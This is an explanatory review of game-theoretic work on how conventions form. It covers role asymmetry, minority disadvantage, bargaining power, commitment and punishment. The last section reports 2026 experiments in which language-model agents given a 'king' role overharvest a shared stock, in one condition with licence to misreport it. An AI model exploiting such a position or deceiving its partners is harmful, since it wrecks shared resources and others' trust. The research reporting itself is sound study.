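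This convention also falls outside Lewis's definition. The outcome is not a coordination equilibrium, because an intruder would gain if the owner alone backed down. It is a convention only in the wider sense that it rests on expectations and could have been different.

### Speakers and listeners

A role produces more inequality the longer an agent keeps it. Suppose that speaking earned 3 points and listening 2 in the classic naming game, where roles are assigned at random in each encounter. After 100 encounters, an agent would usually have spoken between 40 and 60 times, so its average score would lie between 2.4 and 2.6. If roles were permanent, speakers would average 3 and listeners 2, however long the game went on. A researcher who looks only at agents' total scores can therefore miss the advantage of a role when roles change at random.

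Fixed roles also change what agents learn, even if both roles get the same reward. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of ten small neural networks on a reference game. The speaker and the listener see the same set of colours or pictures, and the speaker sends one of 100 symbols to indicate one item in the set. Both get a reward if the listener picks the right item. In the main version, any agent can take either role, while in the comparison version, five agents only speak and the other five only listen.

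Toquebiau and colleagues measured how often the listener chose correctly and how likely two agents were to use the same symbol in the same situation.

| What the agents saw | Success, swapped roles | Success, fixed roles | Same symbol, swapped roles | Same symbol, fixed roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 colours | 99% | 97% | 93% | 6% |
| 2 objects in a photo | 100% | 98% | 94% | 2% |
| 10 faces | 97% | 89% | 83% | 14% |
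| 10 everyday scenes | 97% | 83% | 82% | 10% |

Agents in fixed roles mostly understood each other without having a common language. Each speaker used its own symbols, and the listeners learned all of them. A listener receives only the pictures and the symbol, so it probably treats different speakers' symbols as synonyms. A speaker that never listens has no reason to learn other speakers' symbols. The training rule also adjusts only the listener after a failure, so when roles are fixed, only half the population adapts to other agents' words.

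The main version also trains listeners to imitate speakers, while the fixed-role version does not, so the comparison is not quite even. Toquebiau and colleagues therefore tested the effect of imitation on the faces. Agents that swapped roles used the same symbol 68% of the time even without imitation, while agents in fixed roles did so only 19% of the time even with it. More training did not help much either. Fixed-role populations needed about 20 million encounters to reach 95% success, compared with 500,000 for populations that swapped roles, and their speakers still agreed only 16% of the time at that point.

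Newcomers probably find it harder to understand a group that has no shared language. In a separate test with 100 agents that swapped roles, a new agent needed about 10,000 encounters on average to understand the least uniform languages and fewer than 5,000 to understand the most uniform ones.

These agents have no favourite symbols, and neither role gives its holder authority, as being a boss would. If permanent speakers did have favourites, listeners would probably learn those too, because nothing in the training would push the speakers to give them up.

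### How group membership becomes a role

Roles such as owner or caller change from one encounter to the next, but group membership usually lasts. Membership becomes a role once agents can see it and base their behaviour on it, even if the groups do not differ in any other way.

The LessWrong post *Book Review* gives the example of ballroom dancers. If they come in two equally large groups, such as men and women, the convention that men lead saves each couple from negotiating, and so would the convention that women lead. The convention helps less when people also meet members of their own group. With two equal groups that mix at random, half of all meetings are between groups, and the convention settles who does what in those. In the other half, people who choose at random still succeed only half the time, so overall success rises from 50% to 75%.

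In models where people copy successful members of their own group, populations "inevitably" end up with the two groups in complementary roles, according to a lecture by O'Connor (2025). The models do not determine which group takes which role.

A label that assigns roles can also determine how much each player gets. This is usually modelled as a bargaining game like Affonso's, but with only 10 units to divide and three possible demands: 4, 5 or 6. Here too, both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10, so neither has a better outside option than the other.

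| Own demand | Partner asks for 4 | Partner asks for 5 | Partner asks for 6 | Average against random demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **4** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| **6** | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) explains that a population without visible groups has two stable outcomes when pairs divide 10 units. Either everyone asks for 5, or two-thirds of people ask for 4 and one-third ask for 6. In the second outcome, both demands have an average payoff of 4, while a person who asked for 5 would average only 3.3. An average of 2 units per encounter are wasted, because some pairs ask for too little and others for too much.

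When group membership is visible, this waste disappears from meetings between groups. If one group asks for 6 slightly more often than the other, the other group does better by asking for 4, which makes asking for 6 more profitable. Eventually, either the groups split equally or one always asks for 6 and the other for 4. Both outcomes use all 10 units, but in the unequal one the group that asks for 6 gets the whole gain, and the other group gets no more than it would have averaged in the wasteful mixture.

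Unequal outcomes may be even more common when the groups also have to settle who contributes what. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) finds that in simple models of this kind, unfair conventions are much more likely to emerge than fair ones, although fair ones would also be stable.

### The cultural Red King effect

When the two groups are the same size, neither has an advantage. In Bruner's simulations, nearly 60% of runs ended with an equal split, and each group came out ahead in half of the rest.

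This changes when one group is smaller. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and people meet at random, about 90% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only about 10% of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn how to deal with the other group faster than majority members do.

Bruner models learning with the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that pay better than average spread within a group. If *x*ᵢ is the share of a group that uses strategy *i*, *F*ᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and *F* is the average payoff of the whole group, then

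*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) × *F*ᵢ / *F*.

In this model, an agent's strategy consists of two demands, one it makes when it meets a member of its own group and one when it meets a member of the other group. If every combination is equally common at the start, the share of the minority that asks the majority for 4 rises from 33.3% to 41.9% after one step, because asking for 4 yields the most on average against random demands. The share of the majority that asks the minority for 4 rises only to 34.3%, an increase one-ninth as large.

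If the rest of the minority split evenly between 5 and 6, asking for 6 becomes the majority's best choice once about 71% of the minority ask for 4. When the majority asks for 6, the minority can get only 4 or nothing, and the arrangement is stable. Both groups may settle on 5 before this happens. But with a minority of 1%, about 62% of Bruner's runs ended with the minority getting 4, and fewer than 7% ended with the majority getting 4.

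Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect. Biologists had long called the idea that species gain by evolving quickly the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In 2003, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that when two species benefit each other, the slower one can gain more, which they called the Red King effect. O'Connor compares it to two drivers speeding towards each other, one of whom throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can still turn and therefore has to. In Bruner's model, the majority is slow to change because it has less occasion to learn, not because it chooses to be stubborn.

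O'Connor found the same effect in a model without copying. Each agent remembers the most recent demands it has faced from each group and chooses the best reply to them. In populations of 20, with demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5 and a memory of ten encounters, a large enough majority was almost certain to end up with the bigger share.

Agents may be slow to change because they have long memories, as well as because of group size. O'Connor points to earlier work by the economist Peyton Young, who proved that in a similar bargaining model, the group with the shorter memory does worse, because a few unusual encounters are enough to change its members' behaviour.

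### When the effect reverses or disappears

Whether learning quickly is a disadvantage depends on which demand earns more at the start. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, a quick learner soon finds that asking for 4 is safer than asking for 6. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, asking for 2 earns 2 against random demands, while asking for 8 earns about 2.7. The low demand beats the high one at this stage only if it is above 2.5. This fits O'Connor's simulations, in which the majority had the advantage when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, and the minority did when it was 1 or 2. The minority's advantage was small because most runs with such unequal demands ended in an equal split.

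Several realistic changes favour the majority again. One is risk aversion, which makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. With O'Connor's utility function, a guaranteed 2 units is worth about 3.3, while a one-in-three chance of 8 units is worth only about 2.2. Minority members then learn to ask for little even in the version with 2 and 8. O'Connor also cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more averse to risk, so the effect may be worst for minorities that are already poor.

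O'Connor also added suspicion of strangers to the model. In their first encounter with the other group, agents made the high demand with some probability and otherwise chose at random. Quick learners learn to give way when they meet aggressive partners, so with a minority of 10% and a low demand of 3, raising this probability increased the share of runs in which the majority got more from 20% to about 85%.

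In the Battle of the Sexes, the minority has the advantage. When one group made up 5% of the population in Bruner's simulations, the groups ended up meeting at the minority's favourite restaurant in over 64% of runs. A player gets 10 for meeting at their favourite restaurant and 7 for meeting at the other, so against a partner who chooses at random, the favourite earns 5 on average and the other earns 3.5. The minority, which learns faster, therefore learns to insist on its favourite, and the majority later adapts.

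That result is directly relevant to naming games with conflicting preferences, which have the same structure. In the berry-planting experiment by Köster and colleagues, larger groups usually had the advantage, which seems to contradict Bruner's result. But the agents in that experiment shared one field and could not have a separate convention for each kind of encounter, whereas Bruner's agents can meet their own group in one place and the other group in another.

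Amadae and Watts simulated the Hawk-Dove game with 200 agents divided into a red group and a blue group. Each agent remembered how members of the other group had behaved and chose its best reply. In the main version, agents opened with Hawk at the equilibrium probability *V*/*C*, where *V* is the value of the resource and *C* is the cost of a fight. Eventually, one group always played Hawk against the other, which always played Dove. The Hawk-playing group was more often the majority if a fight cost more than twice the value of the resource, and more often the minority if it cost less.

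However, the result depends heavily on how the model assumes strangers first behave toward each other. The majority won under almost all conditions when every agent opened with Hawk, and the minority did when every agent opened with Dove.

The effect can also disappear, for instance when agents can't reliably recognise the groups. Bruner found that with a minority of 25%, it vanished once agents misread more than about 5% of the labels, and an equal split became by far the most likely result.

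The effect also vanished when Bruner had the same proportion of each group switch, at every step, to the best reply to the whole population's last actions. O'Connor's agents also choose best replies, but they base them on their own encounters, which are unevenly distributed. So the effect should be possible among agents that remember their own partners, as in the language-model naming game, but not among agents that all see the whole population and change their behaviour at the same rate.

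The effect persists when agents prefer to interact with their own group. If a minority makes up 20% of the population and agents meet at random, minority members have 80% of their encounters with the majority, while majority members have 20% of theirs with the minority. A moderate preference for one's own group might lower these figures to 64% and 16%. Minority members would still meet the other group four times as often as majority members do, and Bruner's simulations gave about the same chance of an unequal outcome as without the preference.

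### A test with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned the eight participants in each session to a group of six or a group of two. People played only against the other group, so over 100 rounds each member of the small group played every round, while each member of the large group played about 33.

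The researchers removed the equal split because people in laboratory games tend to choose it out of fairness. Participants could ask only for 4 or 6 out of 10, and two demands of 6 left both players with nothing. Each participant was paid $7 plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds. Participants did not know there were groups. This kept prejudice and group loyalty out of the experiment, but it also prevented them from treating group membership as a role. The experiment tests only the effect of the difference in how often people meet the other group.

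In the first 20 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50%. If every session had matched these averages, a minority member would have earned about 3.7 per encounter and a majority member about 4.1.

The difference in the last 20 rounds is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and so is its growth since the first 20 (*p* = 0.027). But the evidence is fairly weak. The minority asked for 4 more often than the majority did in nine of the 14 sessions, and chance alone would produce nine or more such sessions about 21% of the time, so the result depends on the size of the differences. The minority's rate was over 25 percentage points higher in seven sessions, and the majority's was that much higher in only one. Since the minority had just two members, one stubborn or generous person could shift its average a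 lot. Mohseni and colleagues estimate that an experiment of this size would detect a real effect as large as the one they measured only 58% of the time, and they call the result suggestive.

In the simulations, one group always ends up asking for 6 and the other for 4, but in the experiment, many majority members kept asking for 4 even when most of the minority did too. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these people either disliked getting more than their partner or did not want to risk getting nothing.

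The experiments with language-model agents by Ashery and colleagues and by Affonso do not test the effect. Ashery and colleagues gave their agents no information about groups. Affonso's bargaining game comes closer to a test, but it did not have a majority and a minority either. A proper test would need group labels in the prompt and a separate memory for each group. The labels would have to be neutral, because populations of language models can strongly favour one socially loaded word over another.

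The outcome would probably depend on the model's opening demands. In Affonso's game, Anthropic's models demanded less than half on average. If every agent starts by demanding 4 out of 10, the best reply is to demand 6. Minority members would discover this first, so a population of such cautious models might favour the minority. If every agent starts by demanding 5, no agent gains by changing its demand, and group size should make no difference.

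## What gives one agent power over which convention is adopted

In the bargaining models above, one group can end up with 6 of the 10 units and the other with 4, even though neither has power over the other. Real bargaining partners rarely have such equal power. An employer with many applicants can wait longer than an applicant with one job offer, and a supermarket can replace a farmer more easily than the farmer can find another supermarket to supply.

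An agent has power over a convention if it can move the outcome towards what it prefers, against the preferences of others. The sociologist Max Weber defined power in much the same way. In *Power by Association*, LaCroix and O'Connor (2020) distinguish this "power over" others from "power to", an agent's own capacity to act. Both matter for conventions, because an agent that can withstand the losses from taking risks may shift a convention in its favour without threatening anyone.

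### Outside options

John Nash's principle of maximising the product of the payoffs assumes, in its simple form, that players get nothing without an agreement. His full solution, from 1950, allows for other outside options. If two players' payoffs are *u*₁ and *u*₂ and their outside options are *d*₁ and *d*₂, they should choose the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Each bracket is what one player gains by agreeing. Nash proved that only one solution meets four conditions: no other available agreement is better for both players, players in identical positions get the same payoff, rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the agreement, and neither does removing options that the players would have rejected anyway.

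Suppose the players divide 10 units and both have an outside option of 0. The product is 25 for an equal split and 24 for a split of 6 and 4, so they should take 5 each. Now suppose player 1 has an outside option of 4. An equal split gives a product of (5 − 4) × 5 = 5, while a split of 7 and 3 gives (7 − 4) × 3 = 9, which is the maximum. Player 1 should therefore get 7 and player 2 should get 3.

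A simpler way to reach the same answer is to split the gain from agreement equally. Without an agreement, the players would have 4 units between them, so agreeing adds 6, and each player gets 3 on top of its outside option. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* present Nash's solution as a generalisation of this equal-gains rule. When two players divide 10 units, player 1 gets (10 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, as long as this leaves each player at least its outside option. Only the difference between the outside options matters, so the players split the 10 units equally if both have an outside option of 4.

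The formula also applies to a choice between two conventions. In the restaurant game, the two restaurants tie when neither friend has an outside option, and a fair coin toss is then best. If A would get 4 from a quiet dinner alone, the product is 6 × 7 = 42 for A's favourite and 3 × 10 = 30 for B's. They should always go to A's favourite in that case, even if a coin toss is available.

Economists have used Nash's solution to explain why women do more housework than men. In their models, the outside option is a person's situation after a divorce, which is often worse for women. But LaCroix and O'Connor point out that women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework. The partners' own outside options cannot explain this, which is a reason to look at how conventions form between whole groups.

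### Groups with unequal outside options

*Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (Bruner and O'Connor, 2016) models academics who divide the work and credit for joint projects. One partner might already be more successful, have less to lose if the project fails, or get more out of working alone. The weaker partner could then end up at a disadvantage. O'Connor (2022) explains in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that the more powerful group in such models tended to end up making the high demand, and that a larger difference in power made this more likely.

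The reason is that a low demand is attractive mainly because it is safe, and an agent with a good outside option needs safety less. If the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, an agent that faces random demands can expect the following average payoffs.

| Outside option | Asking for 4 | Asking for 5 | Asking for 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
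| 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Once the outside option is above 2, asking for 4 is no longer the best way to start. Members of the powerful group therefore move towards low demands slowly or not at all, and the other group learns to accommodate them. Peyton Young proved that in a similar model, where agents do not calculate Nash's solution, the population still spends almost all its time there in the long run if mistakes are very rare. The outside options change where the population settles by changing what the agents learn.

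In an example from LaCroix and O'Connor, two agents each choose the best reply to their partner's last four demands. Player 1 remembers one demand for 5 and three for 6, and player 2 remembers four demands for 4. If both outside options are 0, player 1 demands 4 and player 2 demands 6, and neither ever has a reason to change.

If player 1's outside option is 4, the same memories can lead to the opposite convention. Player 1 would have earned 17 points against the demands it remembers by asking for 5, and 16 by asking for 4 or 6. It therefore asks for 5, and the encounter fails, but player 1 still gets 4. It now remembers only demands for 6, so every demand would earn it the same and it chooses at random. If it happens to ask for 6, player 2 will remember two demands for 4, one for 5 and one for 6. Player 2's best reply is then to ask for 4, and the pair can settle on 6 for player 1 and 4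 for player 2.

A whole group can benefit from having one powerful member, an effect called power by association. In LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations, two groups of five agents bargained with each other, and only one of the ten agents had an outside option above 0. As this option rose, the agent's whole group became more likely to get 6 and less likely to get 4. Members of the other group learned to be careful with the powerful agent and then treated the rest of its group the same way. The effect appeared even when the outside option was so low that the powerful agent still did best by following whichever convention emerged.

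One powerful agent had less effect in a larger group, but four powerful agents in a group of 20 had a stronger effect than one in a group of five. Powerful agents also kept their advantage when agents had a separate memory for each partner, as long as agents drew on their experience with the partner's group when they met someone new. This could help explain the housework puzzle, since a woman with a good outside option may still face a convention that formed between men and women in general.

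The more powerful group in these models sometimes gets less because of what its members happen to learn early on. But O'Connor describes a model in which a group that gets more now has a better outside option later. In that model, one group always ended up permanently ahead, and it was very likely to be the group that started with more power.

### Commitment

An agent can also gain power by making itself unable or unwilling to give way. Thomas Schelling made this argument in the 1950s, and *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) formalizes it in a model where players can commit themselves because backing down carries a penalty. In the restaurant game, A normally gets 7 by giving way. If A has promised to pay a third person 8 if it gives way, doing so leaves A with −1, which is worse than the 0 from dining alone. B then has good reason to believe that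 A will insist, and does best by going along.

That reasoning requires B to know about the promise. Simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* show that a learning agent can end up in B's position without knowing anything about its partner. In the version of the Battle of the Sexes used there, if both players chose the same option, the player who preferred it got 3 and the other got 2. If they chose different options, both got nothing. One type of agent knew the payoffs but never looked at what its partner did. For each option it could choose, it worked out the partner's best reply, and then it picked the option that would give it the highest payoff after that reply. This was always its favourite.

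The learning agents estimated the value of each option from the rewards they received. Against this fixed partner, a learner got 0 when it chose its own favourite and 2 when it chose the partner's. It tried both because 30% of its choices were random at first, falling to 1% by the end. After 50,000 rounds in which learners could not base their choices on earlier rounds, the fixed agent had got its favourite against every type of learner. The study calls the fixed agent an "aware human", but no people took part, so the result is about how adaptive agents fare against one that does not adapt.

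Two fixed agents with different favourites never agreed and earned nothing. In Chicken, a version of the Hawk-Dove game, fixed agents also beat the learners, but two that played each other collided in every round and lost 10 points each time.

Commitment therefore benefits an agent only if few others are committed. Suppose agents meet partners with the opposite preference, and a share *c* of those partners never adapt. Suppose also that two adaptive agents always agree and settle on either option equally often, for an average of 2.5 points. A committed agent then expects 3(1 − *c*) points and an adaptive one expects 2*c* + 2.5(1 − *c*), so the committed agent does better only if *c* is below 20%.

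The committed minorities in the naming game also get their name adopted by refusing to adapt, but they don't benefit from the change. A match on either name earns 100 points, so they would do just as well if everyone used the old one. At first they earn less than the others. If they make up 20% of a population in which everyone else uses the old name, they average about −20 points per encounter, compared with 70 for the others. After the switch, everyone gets 100. These agents have influence, but they would have power in the sense used here only if they preferred the name they impose.

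### Punishment

Models can represent punishment as a threat to be carried out if bargaining fails. Nash added such threats to his theory in 1953. A threat lowers the other player's outside option, which has the same effect as raising one's own. If both players start at 0 and player 1 can credibly threaten to reduce player 2 to −4, the formula again gives 7 and 3.

Most threats would also hurt the player who carries them out. Suppose workers and a firm divide 10 units and would otherwise split them equally. If each side would lose 4 in a strike, the threat of one leaves the split unchanged. If the workers would lose 2 and the firm 6, the workers should get 7. The firm must also believe that the workers would go on strike, so a player's power to punish depends partly on whether it can commit to carrying out its threat.

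A model can instead attach the punishment to a particular choice. Suppose meeting at B's favourite restaurant is worth 10 to B, meeting at A's favourite is worth 7, and A can fine B for going to B's favourite. A fine between 3 and 10 makes B prefer the convention of meeting at A's favourite, but B would still go to B's own favourite if A went there. With a fine above 10, B would avoid it whatever A did.

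A weaker party can use threats too. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described how people who are badly off can threaten to destroy an arrangement that benefits both sides. They have to convince the stronger side that they would rather have equality in misery than go on as before. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, saw this reasoning behind much of black South Africans' support for international economic sanctions.

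### Control of information

An agent can also change what others do by changing their beliefs, without changing their payoffs. For example, B should go to A's favourite restaurant if the chance of finding A there is above about 59%. Anyone who decides which past cases B hears about can push B's estimate above that figure. If the belief spreads, it can become true, because more people will then choose the option that everyone expects.

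Controlling a public signal is even more useful. If the two friends follow a coin toss and A secretly uses a coin that always lands on A's side, they will go to A's favourite every time. B still does best by following the coin, and can change this only by noticing the pattern and getting A to accept a different signal.

A group can also gain an advantage in bargaining from better networks for sharing information, as in a model by Edoardo Gallo that O'Connor reports. The effect resembles the advantage of a longer memory.

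Ullmann-Margalit discussed how a favoured party can protect its position by managing what others notice. According to Sunstein's *Where Do Norms Come From?*, the party can hide how well off it is, persuade the others to compare themselves with someone else, or convince them that they are better off than they used to be. In a model, these tactics would change what agents know about each other's payoffs, and most models of conventions treat that knowledge as fixed.

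### Position and choice of partners

An agent with many partners in a network affects the memories of more agents than one with few partners. This is why far fewer committed agents could overturn a convention in Passaro and colleagues' network when they were at the hubs than when they had few contacts. Like other committed minorities, agents at the hubs have influence, which becomes power once they prefer one of the options.

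Being able to leave a partner also gives an agent power. *Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models cooperation among unequal agents that can choose their partners. According to the paper, earlier models of unequal power usually assumed that a bully's advantage stays the same. But a dominant agent gains little from winning every conflict if nobody will deal with it. In Nash's formula, a new potential partner improves the weaker agent's outside option.

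O'Connor describes models by Popa and colleagues in which unequal conventions between groups collapse if agents can change groups, because those who get less move to the group that gets more. Powerful agents therefore have an incentive to adopt markers that set them apart and make the inequality stable. In related models, powerful groups learned to pay attention to markers that are easy to recognise and hard to change. O'Connor and her co-authors connect this result to race.

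### Whether power explains where conventions come from

These models show how power can affect a convention, but researchers disagree about how far power explains the origin of real conventions. Some hold that conventions arise when many individuals adjust to each other without anyone aiming at the result. Others hold that conventions mostly reflect what the stronger party wanted and was able to get.

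The case for undirected adjustment is strongest for unequal conventions, even though power seems the obvious explanation for them. The models in which identical groups settle on a split of 6 and 4 contain no coercion, which O'Connor considers part of what makes them so useful. If inequality can arise between groups that start out the same, an unequal convention is not enough to show that anybody imposed it. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) argue in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* that some unequal practices, such as customary crop shares and polite forms of address for superiors, have lasted too long for deliberate intervention by elites to explain them adequately. They add that new norms have often spread well before any law recognised them.

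The political scientist Jack Knight argued in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993) that social institutions are a by-product of conflicts over who gets what, and that inequalities of power shape how those conflicts end. In the chapter *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, he argues that people who know a rule will affect their share have a reason to fight over the rule itself. Other theories often mention such conflicts but concentrate on how individual choices add up to something that benefits everyone. For Knight, this doesn't explain why a society has one particular rule when others would also have worked. *Power and Political Institutions* similarly criticizes theories of political institutions, which discuss power a great deal but still start from voluntary exchange.

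*The Emergence of Norms* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1977) suggests how power might work through a norm. An unequal arrangement can be an equilibrium and still be fragile, because the disadvantaged may accept a loss to narrow the gap. The favoured side could use force or share some of its benefits to preserve the arrangement, but a norm is more effective. Once people believe that the arrangement ought to continue, they see challenging it as wrong as well as risky. Ullmann-Margalit called such norms "norms of partiality" and gave private property and inheritance as examples. The norm seems impersonal, which hides what she called "an exercise of power".

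Piper objected that Ullmann-Margalit denied that the favoured side pursues such a strategy consciously but did not offer another explanation of how the norms come about. Sunstein doubted her examples of property and inheritance because the law protects both, perhaps more than social norms do, and because property can also be seen as a solution to a problem that everyone shares. Both objections point to the same weakness in her account, which is that a norm's usefulness to the powerful does not show that they created it.

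Hwang and colleagues explain unequal conventions without an elite that designs them, but the people in their model have a sense of their group's interests. Members of a rich group and a poor group meet in pairs and need to use the same contract. Suppose the unequal contract gives the rich member 6 and the poor member 3, the equal one gives each 5, and a mismatch gives both nothing. Nearly everyone chooses the best reply to what the other group is doing, but occasionally someone deviates. If enough members of one group happen to deviate at once, the other group switches and the convention changes.

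In a society with 100 rich and 200 poor people, a poor person who expects the unequal contract switches to the equal one when more than 3/8 of the rich (at least 38 people) offer it. A rich person makes the same switch when more than 6/11 of the poor (at least 110 people) insist on it. The table shows the smallest number of deviations that can end each convention.

| Who deviates | To end the unequal convention | To end the equal convention |
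| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, by mistake | 38 rich people | 63 rich people |
| Only people whose group would gain | 110 poor people | 63 rich people |

If deviations are random mistakes, as in the standard models, the equal convention is harder to end and so lasts longer. But the unequal one then ends because the rich accidentally offer better terms, which is not how such changes usually happen. If only people whose group would gain deviate, the unequal convention lasts longer, even though it produces 9 units per pair instead of 10. The poor are at a disadvantage because there are so many of them. If there were only 100, it would take just 55 of them deviating to end the unequal convention. In Bruner's model, by contrast, the smaller group is at a disadvantage because it learns faster.

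The assumption about deviations has some experimental support. Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people departed from their best reply about 2% of the time when the best reply was also their preferred option, and about 21% of the time when it was not. Moral indignation may motivate such departures, since it can lead disadvantaged people to give up some of their material interests to change things (Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein, *Inequality and Indignation*, 2002).

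Network position can make the unequal convention even more stable. The result also holds if the poor mostly deal with people nearby while the elite has wider contacts. In the published version of the paper, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) apply this to employers and workers and find that an unequal wage convention can survive even when individual workers refuse to accept it.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that each person decides independently whether to deviate. Trade unions and protest movements exist largely to get people to act at the same time, which could turn a large group's size into an advantage. The model also leaves out punishment for breaking a convention. This is a serious omission because police and courts enforced one of its own examples, segregated seating on buses in the southern United States.

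The two sides partly address different questions. Models without power show that an unequal convention can arise without it, but they cannot show that power was absent in a particular case. If two groups differ only in their labels, each should come out ahead about equally often. If the group with the better outside options consistently comes out ahead across societies, power is the better explanation. A convention that shifts when those outside options change would be even stronger evidence of power.

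### Whether a forced pattern is still a convention

Lewis's conditions for a convention concern what people do, expect and want now, not how the pattern began. If an occupying army orders a country to drive on the right and then leaves, people may keep driving on the right because they expect others to. They are then following a convention, and the army only supplied the first precedents.

While the force continues, whether the pattern is still a convention depends on what the force does to the alternative. If A fines B 5 points for going to B's favourite restaurant, both would still do better meeting there than dining alone. They meet at A's favourite because each expects the other to be there, so this is still a convention, although the fine has made A's favourite relatively more attractive to B. If the fine is 12 points, B would avoid B's own favourite even if A were there. B's behaviour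 then no longer depends on what B expects A to do, and the pattern is no longer a convention by Lewis's definition, which requires an alternative that both would want to follow.

Knight similarly distinguished conventions, which people follow because it is in their interest, from formal rules, which an outside authority enforces with sanctions. As he explains in the chapter *Stability and Change*, formal rules often build on existing conventions, so a pattern can move from one category to the other. Many real patterns are probably mixed. On a segregated bus, some passengers may have sat where they did because of what other passengers expected, and others only because they feared arrest.

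An outside option, which is what an agent would get without an agreement, can also remove the agent's reason to follow a convention. An agent with an outside option of 4 gains nothing from a convention that gives it 4, though it may still go along. A partner with an outside option of 0 gets its whole payoff from the same convention.

The hardest cases are those in which power has affected what people want. Sunstein discusses people who come to prefer an arrangement that disadvantages them, and people who only pretend to accept it because they fear the consequences of objecting. The first group could satisfy Lewis's conditions even though power shaped their preferences. The second group may not, but they behave the same way as long as the threat lasts. The difference would show only after the threat had gone, when the second group would have a reason to try something else.

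## Experiments with unequal power among language-model agents

In the bargaining models, the researcher decides how an agent with a good outside option learns and what it does with its advantage. Language-model agents have habits from training, so they may not use an advantage, or may defer to a partner that has no power over them. Several studies from 2026 put such agents in unequal positions, some by giving one agent more rights than the others and some by giving it only a more prestigious title.

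### A king and a shared stock

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a simulation called SovSim, in which four copies of a language model draw on a shared stock of 120 units. SovSim follows an experiment with people that Cox, Ostrom and Walker described in *Bosses and Kings* (2011).

In each round, an agent takes between 0 and 30 units, in steps of three. It earns a third of a point for every unit it takes and a quarter of a point for every unit the four agents leave behind. The remainder then doubles, up to the original 120. The game lasts 12 rounds but ends early if fewer than 12 units remain.

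If all four agents take 15 units, 60 remain, each agent earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, and the stock recovers fully. Twelve such rounds would earn each agent 240 points. If three agents take 15 and the fourth, which has no limit, takes the remaining 75, the fourth earns 25 points, the others earn 5 each, and the game ends. The fourth agent gains 5 points in that round but loses up to 220 later. In the last round it has no later points to lose, so against partners that always take 15, it would do best to take 15 for eleven rounds and everything in the twelfth, for a total of 245.

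Borah compared four conditions. In the first, four equal agents choose at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss sees what they took before taking up to 30 units. In the third, three peasants choose first, and a king may then take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the stock at the start of each round. The peasants cannot see the stock, and their instructions warn that the announcement may be false.

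The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
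| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 52 of 55 | 36 of 55 | 15 of 55 | 7 of 55 |

Borah also reports these results as an average fall per model compared with equals, which was 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who may misreport. The direction is clear, but the effective sample is smaller than the 55 runs per condition. Borah set the models' randomness to zero, and several models earned exactly the same total in all five runs. Repeating such a run adds little evidence, so it is safer to count 11 observations per condition, one per model.

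The limit on what a boss can take made a large difference. Among the six models in Borah's main comparison, games lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king, although both move last and see what the others took. As boss, for example, GPT-5 took about 30 units in every round and each worker took about 9. The total was about 57, so the stock recovered. If the agents emptied it in the last round, which would fit their earnings, the boss ended with about 293 points and each worker with about 216. When GPT-5 played a king, its games lasted less than four rounds.

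A king can reduce the stock without taking anything if the peasants expect it to take whatever they leave. A peasant with that expectation will earn only from its own share, so it should take the full 30 units. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned this way. If all three peasants take 30 units, only 30 remain, and the stock will be at half its original size in the next round even if the king takes nothing.

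Other models failed for different reasons. In one game, the peasants left 78 units and GPT-4o mini's king took 72. It correctly calculated that this would earn it 25.5 points in that round, but it ignored later rounds. Poor arithmetic did not explain this, since GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions in a separate test. Llama's agents meant to preserve the stock but did not adjust as it shrank. In the first round, the peasants took 15 units each and the king took 60, so 15 remained and doubled to 30. The peasants then took 9 each, which left only 3.

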